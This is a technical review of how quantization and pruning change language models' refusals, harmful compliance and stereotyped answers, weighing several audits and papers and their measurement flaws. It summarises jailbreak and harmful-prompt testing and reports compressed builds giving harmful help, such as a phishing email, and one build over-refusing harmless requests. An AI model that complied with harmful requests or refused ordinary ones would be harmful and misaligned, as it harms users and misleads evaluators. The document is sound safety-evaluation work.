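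Even a test of written answers may miss degradation in replies to harmful requests. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B kept a high score on InFoBench, an instruction-following test, in every format they tried. Yet in one of those formats, INT4, the model often responded to harmful requests with repetitive text.

Text-similarity scores compare an answer with a reference answer. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A large drop in score shows that the answers have changed. A rise is harder to interpret, because an answer can move closer to the reference in length or style without becoming more correct.

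### Kadadekar's audit of quality and refusal

Kadadekar tested the common shortcut of skipping safety tests if a compressed model's quality holds up. The audit covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, in GGUF formats down to 2 bits and in AWQ and GPTQ. It has 51 rows, each showing one model in one format. Six rows are baselines, which leaves 45 builds.

The audit calls a build a "hidden danger" if quality falls by no more than 2 points while refusal falls by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account from the same research programme, shows that these losses were measured with a keyword detector that uses about 15 phrases. It also gives a judge model's figures for seven of the nine builds. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

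| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, keywords | Refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
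| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

Chance is not the main problem. Every keyword figure is a multiple of 1/220, which matches the 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreak prompts that each build received. The smallest loss, 12.27 points, is a net loss of 27 prompts. Even if 28% of labels had changed, as they did in the least stable model that Abbas and colleagues tested, a net loss of 27 would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

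The detector is a bigger concern because it misses hedged refusals and contractions such as "I can't". As a result, its measure of refusal for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M differs from the judge's by 65 points. By the judge's figures, Llama-3.2-1B's Q3_K_S build and Qwen2.5-7B's Q2_K build lost less than 4 points and would not meet the rule.

The keyword detector can also understate a loss. The audit's largest fall in refusal under GPTQ is 68 points by keywords and 51 by the judge's labels, but these figures come from different builds. The build that fell 68 points by keywords fell 44 by the judge's labels. None of the four smaller models fell as much as 51 points by the judge's labels, so that fall seems to come from one of the two 7B-class models. By keywords, refusal in those two models fell by only 12 and 19 points under GPTQ.

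Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them and changed none of the flagged rows. This agreement offers limited support, because the rule depends on the keyword figures, and the first judge's labels already contradict two rows. The label counts in the technical report also indicate that Qwen 2.5 7B judged the Llama baselines while Gemma 3 12B judged the Llama AWQ and GPTQ builds, so part of the apparent fall for these models could come from the change of judge.

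The quality scores come from 735 ordinary prompts, such as summaries, coding tasks and general questions, so they don't measure whether the replies to harmful prompts were coherent. Banterhearts attributes the BERTScore gains to longer, more fluent harmful answers, but the quality test contained no harmful requests. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the quality results, calls the Llama gains inflated. The phi-2 build gained 3.2 points on BERTScore but lost 6.2 on an automatic coherence score, so the 2-point rule would have disqualified it if applied to coherence instead.

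The baselines ran in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. All seven flagged AWQ and GPTQ builds therefore differ from their baselines in software as well as compression. A difference in prompt formatting or default settings could change answer style and refusal together. A 16-bit run in Transformers would test this, but neither the audit nor the technical report includes one.

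A model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily give more harmful help. On the AdvBench requests alone, phi-2's refusal rate fell from 91% to 1% after compression when measured by keywords, but the judge still found refusals in 32% of the compressed build's replies. Banterhearts, which published the build, says in its model card that the fall does not prove the build unsafe. The judge had no label for broken text, and no person checked the replies.

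Kadadekar also found that compressed models that lost more refusals began their remaining refusals in more varied ways (r = −0.78), and the technical report treats this loss of stock openings as the mechanism. Part of the correlation could come from the detector, which misses more refusals when their wording varies. In the most extreme case, phi-2's GPTQ build, the detector found one refusal in 100 AdvBench replies, so the figures on opening words describe a single reply.

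The audit compared three quality scores with several safety scores within each model. Each of the 36 pairings correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. With only 5 to 8 builds per model, noise alone would often produce this. If quality and safety were unrelated, a given pairing would show both signs across six independent models 97% of the time.

In the audit, refusal fell sharply by both measures in several builds that would have passed the quality check, so acceptable quality is no reason to skip a safety test. The audit doesn't show that those builds gave more harmful help, or that compression changed safety separately from capability.

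### Kaya's two settings

Kaya looked for changes in harmful compliance itself, then tested whether general damage could explain them. Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three chat models with their originals in two settings. In the forced start described earlier, the test supplies the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. In the other setting, the model opens its own reply to the 400 held-out jailbreak prompts. The table shows how far each 4-bit copy shifted, in percentage points, in the rate of harmful replies for the first setting and fulfilled requests for the second.

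| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model opens its own reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's +6.2 and Llama-3.2-3B's −10.3 were significant after correction, and they went in opposite directions. Llama Guard's labels gave changes in the same directions (+11.0 and −7.2). Llama's fall doesn't mean it got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the compressed model also refused more harmless requests in the same style.

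The two settings used different prompts, so Kaya also supplied a generic compliant opening to the jailbreak prompts. Llama's shift disappeared (−1.3 points), which suggests that it depends on the opening Llama generates itself. Qwen2.5-3B also showed no significant shift in this test, so its increase may depend on the type of prompt as well as on the opening.

If a general loss of capability had caused the shifts, builds that lost more capability should have shifted further. Kaya measured capability by how well each build predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The table shows the results as perplexity, for the setting in which each model had shifted.

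| Build | Qwen2.5-3B: perplexity | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0% | +0.7 | 0% | −1.3 |
| AWQ | +8% | +4.8 | +3% | +1.0 |
| Default 4-bit | +15% | +6.2 | +4% | −10.3 |
| GPTQ | failed | excluded | +4% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | +30% | −0.7 | +7% | −16.0 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 raised perplexity the most but didn't increase harmful replies. For Llama, MXFP4 also raised perplexity the most and produced the largest safety shift, which would fit general weakening. But Llama's AWQ and default builds had almost the same perplexity, and their safety shifts differed by 11 points.

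### Matched perturbations

Capability scores can't show whether any disturbance of the same size would have moved the model in the same direction. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error E for every weight W that the 4-bit build rounds, then made 16-bit copies of the model with altered versions of that error.

If a weight of 0.053 rounds to 0.060, its error E is +0.007. The sign-reversed copy stores 0.046, the half-size copy 0.0565 and the double-size copy 0.067. A shuffled copy adds the error of another weight in the same block of 64. A random copy adds bell-curve noise, scaled so that each row of weights changes by as much in total as it did under rounding.

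| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: perplexity | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +15% | +6.2 | +4% | −10.3 |
| Sign reversed | +14% | −3.0 | +6% | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +17% to +20% | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | +7% | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three copies | +15% to +19% | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6% to +7% | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
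| Half size | +3% | +2.7 | +0.5% | −5.8 |
| Double size | +135% | +10.7 | +25% | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random copies raised perplexity about as much as the real error, or slightly more, but their average shift was only +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. The real builds differed from those averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points respectively, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. A disturbance of this size therefore doesn't generally shift either model in the same direction as its 4-bit build.

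The sign-reversed copies help separate general damage from the effect of the particular error. General damage should shift the real and reversed copies in the same direction, so the average of their shifts estimates it. For Llama, that average is (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2, or −3.3 points, with an interval from −6.6 to 0.0. General damage could therefore account for up to about a third of Llama's shift. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same calculation gives +1.6 points out of a shift of +6.2.

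Applying half of the real compression error to Llama's weights cut its compliance by 5.8 points (p = 0.0022) but raised perplexity by only 0.5%. This is probably because training brought the model close to its best predictions, so a small weight change in either direction raises perplexity only slightly, and the increase grows roughly with the square of the change. Refusal has no such optimum, and in this study it changed almost in proportion to the error. Halving the error therefore removed most of the perplexity increase but only about half of the safety shift.

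These results make general weakening a poor explanation for most of either shift, but several gaps remain:

- Kaya ran no task benchmark. The builds could have lost some ability that predicting harmless replies doesn't measure, such as following a long, disguised request.
- The only human annotator was Kaya, who labelled replies from the supplied-opening test. Llama's shift therefore rests on automatic judges.
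- Six draws are few. Llama's three shuffled copies alone averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, while its three random copies averaged +2.5.

The small number of draws also limits what can be concluded from the averages. Llama's six shifts have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real build is 1.8 standard deviations from their mean, so a seventh random copy could plausibly have shifted as far. For Qwen2.5-3B, the distance is 2.8 standard deviations. The experiment shows that the direction of the shift depends on the exact error in a build, but it doesn't show that rounding harms refusal more than random noise of the same size. The real error may be like another random draw, whose direction nobody can predict without testing the build.

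Measurements inside the model haven't removed that need. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and Kaya measured how far each build moved along it. The default build of Qwen2.5-3B moved the expected way, but so did builds whose behaviour hadn't changed. Kadadekar tried four internal measures on 17 versions of the audit's models, and none picked out the flagged builds.

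### Choosing between general degradation and a specific safety change

The tester can work through these steps in order.

1. Run a 16-bit baseline in the same program as the build, with the same prompt format. Before seeing any results, decide how much capability loss would be acceptable.
2. Measure perplexity and at least one task that requires written answers about as long as those in the safety test. If the build can't write usable text, the verdict is general degradation and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
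3. Measure the shift in harmful compliance, counting only coherent replies as compliance. If the interval includes zero or two sound judges disagree about the direction, the verdict is undetermined.
4. Test other builds of the same model with a similar capability loss, made by different methods.
5. If the cause is still unclear, make sign-reversed and half-size copies of the error, plus as many shuffled and random copies as time allows. This needs no retraining. Kaya's whole study took about 108 hours of computing on one Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory.

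A safety shift counts as **general degradation** if capability fell by more than the margin and other builds or random copies with a similar capability loss shift the same way. It counts as a **specific safety change** if it appears even though the capability loss is clearly within the margin, or if copies that lost as much capability don't show it on average. Any other result is **undetermined**, including a single build in which capability and safety both fell.

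| Build | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPTQ (Kaya) | Perplexity up about 11,000-fold | General degradation |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit (Kaya) | Equally damaged copies average +0.4 points, against +6.2 | Specific change towards harm |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit (Kaya) | Half the error gives −5.8 points at +0.5% perplexity | Mostly a specific change, towards refusing |
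| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ (Kadadekar) | Baseline ran in another program, and nobody checked coherence | Undetermined |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ (Kadadekar) | BERTScore down 13.0 points and judged refusal down 29.5, with the same two gaps | Undetermined, though general degradation is plausible |

The two findings of specific change apply only to the setting where Kaya made them, and results from a task benchmark could still lead to their revision. Not knowing the cause does not justify releasing a build whose harmful compliance has clearly risen. If the change is specific, another compression method may remove it at the same model size, as AWQ did for Llama.

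## Judging published claims that compression makes models safer or less safe

Published studies disagree about whether compression makes language models safer or less safe. The six discussed here, from 2024 to 2026, show how much a headline result can depend on the way a study measures safety.

Three papers report some improvements in safety after compression. *Compressed but Compromised* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025) found that models became harder to jailbreak after losing 10 to 30% of their weights or after quantization to as few as 4 bits. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that compression could reduce toxic text while making the portrayal of social groups worse. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that moderate quantization improved some ethics and fairness scores, but removing half the weights did widespread damage.

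Two other studies report safety losses. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded that compression systematically weakens refusals in models meant for phones, vehicles and other local devices. Kharinaev and colleagues found that no method was safest for every model. In the sixth study, Ferrara reported that compressed models passed refusal tests but volunteered stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions.

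In the table, "unreported" means that the paper doesn't give the item, which doesn't prove that the researchers skipped it. A dash marks an item that the table doesn't assess.

| Study | Judge | Prompts | Coherence check | Harmless prompts | Decoding | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compressed but Compromised* | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Xu, Gupta and colleagues | Rules and a moderation model | – | – | – | – | – |
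| Hong and colleagues | The benchmark's scoring rules | – | Off-format answers count as refusals | Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts | – | Three repeats for one pruning method |
| Li and colleagues | Keyword list | 100 | Unreported | Unreported | Greedy, 64 tokens | Unreported |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, and people for four models | 1,067 | "Error" class in the human labels | Unreported | – | Agreement between annotators, no intervals |
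| Ferrara | Two language models, and a person for 80 answers | 320 in the main stereotype test | Counts answers that only repeat the prompt | XSTest | Temperature 0.7, five replies, 4,096 tokens | 95% intervals |

### Refusals lost and gained in edge models

Li and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model at 16 bits, at 8 bits, in NF4, and after setting the smallest 10% or 20% of its weights to zero. They rely mainly on safety erosion, the share of prompts that the original model refused and the compressed model answered. Safety erosion was 5% for Llama-3.2-1B in NF4.

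This measure counts only lost refusals. The paper also gives the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, which was 21% for the same build. So 16 prompts must have moved the other way, and the build refused 11 more prompts than the original did. (This subtraction assumes that both figures are shares of all 100 prompts, which fits the fact that every published figure is a whole percentage.)

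The same calculation works for every build. The totals below cover all six models, so each row is out of 600.

| Compression | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 19 | 24 | +5 |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 34 | 46 | +12 |
| 10% of weights removed | 28 | 35 | +7 |
| 20% of weights removed | 44 | 40 | −4 |

Of the 24 comparisons, 12 show more refusals after compression, 6 show fewer and 6 show no net change. None of the six decreases is significant by McNemar's test. The most lopsided decrease is in Qwen-2.5-7B with 20% of its weights removed, which lost 7 refusals and gained 2 (p = 0.18). The published numbers therefore don't support the conclusion that compression systematically reduces refusals.

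They don't show that the models stayed safe, either. Mistral-7B's 4-bit build lost 9 refusals and gained 9, for a net change of zero, but with 100 prompts the 95% interval is about ±8 points. The labels are also doubtful. The detector counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a word such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful", so it would miss a loss of safety in a model that gives full instructions with a warning attached. It also received at most 64 tokens of each reply. Some of the 8-bit changes may come from batching, because the study used LLM.int8().

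Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models withstand compression better. That fits the two Llama models, but at 4 bits the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 changed only 5 labels, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral changed 18. Another of their measures, the model's uncertainty about its first token, didn't track the label changes well. It barely moved in the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B, which changed 21 labels, but rose clearly in the 4-bit build of Qwen-2.5-7B, which changed 8.

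The paper illustrates the danger with a compressed model that writes a phishing email the original model refused to write. The example comes from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which isn't one of the six models in the results. It shows that a refusal can turn into help after compression, but not how often the opposite happens.

### Light pruning and jailbreak resistance

*Compressed but Compromised* reports that light pruning makes models safer. In Li and colleagues' tests, the six edge models gained a net 7 refusals out of 600 with 10% of weights removed and lost 4 with 20% removed. Neither result is clear evidence of a change. Both studies can still be right, because Li and colleagues used plain requests and *Compressed but Compromised* tested jailbreaks.

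A compressed model may resist more jailbreaks without being any better at recognising harm. A jailbreak often asks the model to do something elaborate, such as play a character who has no rules. A slightly weakened model may fail at that task, or it may refuse more prompts written in that style, whether or not they are harmful, as Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B did.

The abstract of *Compressed but Compromised* reports which way the result went but gives no rates and doesn't mention harmless prompts. The study examines the refusal direction inside the models, but Kaya found that movement along that direction isn't a reliable sign of changed behaviour, so this analysis can't replace a test of harmless requests.

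Prasad and Pal's results suggest that 4-bit quantization often does no harm, but not that it generally makes a model safer.

### Heavier pruning and the trust scores of 2024

Hong and colleagues tested three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model built on Llama. They removed two of every four weights from each model by three methods, producing nine pruned models. All nine lost a lot of general ability, scoring 13 to 26 points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

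Of the 72 trust scores for the pruned models (eight per model), 42 fell and 30 rose. One pruned version of Vicuna lost 19.0 points on MMLU and 38.0 on stereotypes, but gained 28.1 on fairness and 22.3 on ethics.

The scoring rules may explain some of these gains. Many of the questions expect one of a few set answers, such as "agree" or "disagree". Hong and colleagues count any other reply as a refusal, and they point out that it may come from a failure to understand the question and not from caution. What happens next depends on the test:

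- In a test of accuracy under adversarial wording, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.
- In the fairness test, it counts as a negative answer.
- In the privacy test, it counts as safe, because it leaks nothing.

A model that wrote only gibberish would therefore score zero on the first test and perfectly on the third. It would also look fair on a test that compares false positives between groups, because it would give every group the same negative answer. The paper marks scores where the refusal rate changed by more than 10 points, so readers can see where this problem is likely to be serious.

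Quantization to 8 bits shrinks a model about as much as this kind of pruning does but did far less damage. Across the six 8-bit builds, every score but one moved by less than 3 points. The exception was a GPTQ build of Vicuna, whose toxicity score improved by 20.1 points while its MMLU score didn't change. A nearly lossless copy shouldn't become so much less toxic. Something else may have differed between the two runs, or the toxicity score may be unstable. Either possibility is a reason to be cautious about the paper's other finding, that moderate quantization improves ethics and fairness.

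Xu, Gupta and colleagues studied the Llama 2 and Tülu 2 model families. According to a review table by Kharinaev and colleagues, they scored the text with rules and with OpenAI's moderation service. A toxicity classifier detects offensive content, so a damaged model may score better just because broken text contains few insults. The broken build of Gemma-7B that Al Hakim and colleagues tested shows how large this kind of effect can be.

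The two 2024 papers agree that pruning does more damage than quantization, and that finding has held up better. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) looks for the cause of this difference in the models' internal refusal mechanism. It also proposes a repair that artificially strengthens the refusal direction after compression. But given the losses on MMLU, the harm from removing half the weights looks like general degradation, and the scores don't show a separate loss of safety.

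Hong and colleagues also warned that 3-bit quantization can reduce trustworthiness without hurting ordinary performance. Kadadekar's audit later found the same pattern for refusals, though it had the software and judging problems described in the previous section.

### Which method is safest

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantization methods on two models. The figures here come from an earlier version of their study, which covers 24 settings; a later version covers 66 quantized variants. QUIK leaves some important weights unrounded, while AQLM and QUIP# round weights in groups rather than one at a time. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model classified as safe.

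| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.25 | 76.38 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.50 | 83.13 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.44 | 79.48 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.03 | 77.88 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.25 | 70.10 |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. It scored 3.75 points better than AWQ on Llama and 6.75 points worse on Mistral. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,067 prompts these gaps are roughly 3 and 4 standard errors, even if the two methods' results are treated as independent rather than paired by prompt. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

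Judge error is harder to rule out. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 8% of replies, which is larger than either gap. Its error also changed with compression. For Llama's 2-bit QUIP# build, the judge measured an 8.8-point fall in safe replies, while the annotators measured 11.8. The annotators labelled no Mistral replies, so half of the reversal depends on the judge alone.

The study also shows that the measured safety loss depends on the choice of test. To build a harder set of prompts, the researchers asked GPT-4o ten times how likely a model was to refuse each question, dropped questions with an average below 50%, and reviewed the rest by hand. AWQ lowered Llama's safety score by 0.6 points on the original set and by 3.6 points on the harder one.

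A multiple-choice safety test failed to detect a far larger difference, between Llama and a copy that someone had deliberately altered to stop it refusing. People rated 90.59% of the original's replies safe, compared with 58.67% of the copy's, yet both models scored 73.9% on the test. A compressed model could therefore keep its score on such a test despite losing much of its tendency to refuse.

### Stereotypes in a quarter of open answers

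The claim about stereotypes reached a wide audience through the article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026). It reports that compressed models produce unprompted stereotypes in 24 to 27% of open answers, and that a model can pass every safety test and "still reach users measurably more biased". One prompt is a question about whether to enforce a strict schedule at workshops in Lisbon and Havana. It doesn't call for a generalisation about either city's people, but a model may make one.

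"More biased" implies a comparison with the uncompressed model, but neither the article nor the first version of *QuantiBias*, the paper behind it, gives that model's rate. The paper's results for this test start at 4 bits, where 23.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's answers contained a stereotype. The rate was 26.7% for a "2-bit" build and 26.6% for a 1-bit build.

The revised paper, with labels from November 2026, supplies the missing figures. Before compression, Qwen already endorsed a stereotype in 29.5% of answers according to one judge and 27.1% according to the other. For Gemma-4-31B, the rates were 31.0% and 27.3%. No compressed build showed a rise of 3 points or more with an interval that excluded zero.

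The first version did report a rise with compression under one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 4.2% of answers at 4 bits to 7.8% at 1 bit. Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family as the tested model, and its rates were several times lower than those of the outside judge, under which the rate barely rose between 2 bits and 1 bit. The model refused close to 98% of harmful requests at every level of compression. This supports the other half of the claim, although a test with scores so near the maximum could miss a modest loss.

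A second test in the paper gives better evidence of an effect. The model has to continue an article whose opening stereotypes a group. A rebuttal is an answer that declines to continue or corrects the stereotype. The next table shows the percentage-point change in the share of rebuttals relative to the 16-bit model, counting an answer as a rebuttal only if both judges did.

| Build | All answers | Only answers that continue the article |
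|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3-bit | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen, "2-bit" (2.79 bits per weight) | −23.4 | −5.3 |
| Qwen, IQ1_M (smaller still) | −44.4 | −19.3 |
| Bonsai-27B, 1-bit | −30.5 | −27.8 |
| Gemma, 3-bit | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemma, "2-bit" (2.22 bits per weight) | −12.5 | −12.4 |

The 3-bit builds changed little, but all four smaller builds contradicted stereotypes less often. For Qwen's "2-bit" build, most of the drop comes from answers that only repeated the opening, which made up 26% of its output. These answers contain the stereotype, so a judge can mistake them for endorsements. In the first version of the paper, endorsements rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% in this build. In the revised version, the endorsement rates of both builds are within about a percentage point of the uncompressed model's.

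Bonsai-27B's fall, by contrast, barely shrinks when the echoes are removed, and its rate of endorsing stereotypes was 20.4 percentage points higher than 16-bit Qwen's. But Bonsai-27B is a separate model designed to run at 1 bit, so we can't attribute the difference to rounding alone.

Qwen's 3-bit build declined to continue 7.5 percentage points less often than the original, but it wrote corrections into the article 7.5 points more often. The total share of rebuttals was the same, so a detector that counted only refusals would have wrongly shown a safety loss on this test.

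The size of the larger falls remains uncertain. On a sample of 80 answers, weighted to represent the whole set, the main judge found rebuttals in 75.9% and a person found them in 47.1%. None of the 80 came from an uncompressed model, so we don't know whether the judge overcounts equally before and after compression. Ferrara also had the second judge relabel 75 answers that it had called endorsements, and within a day it changed 24 of those labels, probably because an automatic software update had added text to its prompt.

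### Which claims stand

| Claim | Verdict | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Light pruning and 4-bit quantization make models harder to jailbreak | Ambiguous | Harmless requests in the same jailbreak style, and a coherence check |
| Compression reduces toxic text | Ambiguous | The toxicity rate among coherent replies only |
| Moderate quantization improves ethics and fairness | Ambiguous | A second baseline run, and a separate class for off-format answers |
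| Removing half the weights harms trustworthiness | Stands, mainly as general degradation | Other builds with the same loss on MMLU |
| Compression systematically weakens refusals in edge models | Unsupported by the net counts | Human labels for the prompts whose label changed, and more prompts |
| No 4-bit method is safest for every model | Stands for the two models tested | Human labels for Mistral's replies |
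| Compression causes stereotypes in a quarter of open answers | Contradicted by the uncompressed rate | More prompts, to rule out a smaller rise |
| Builds below 3 bits contradict stereotypes less often | Stands in direction, but not in size | Human labels for answers from the 16-bit models |

Several of these measurements don't require rerunning the models, provided the researchers kept the replies. In the edge-model study, 270 labels changed across the 24 comparisons. One person could read the 540 replies involved, two for each changed label, in a few days and find out whether the losses and gains were real. This wouldn't show whether the detector had missed other changes.
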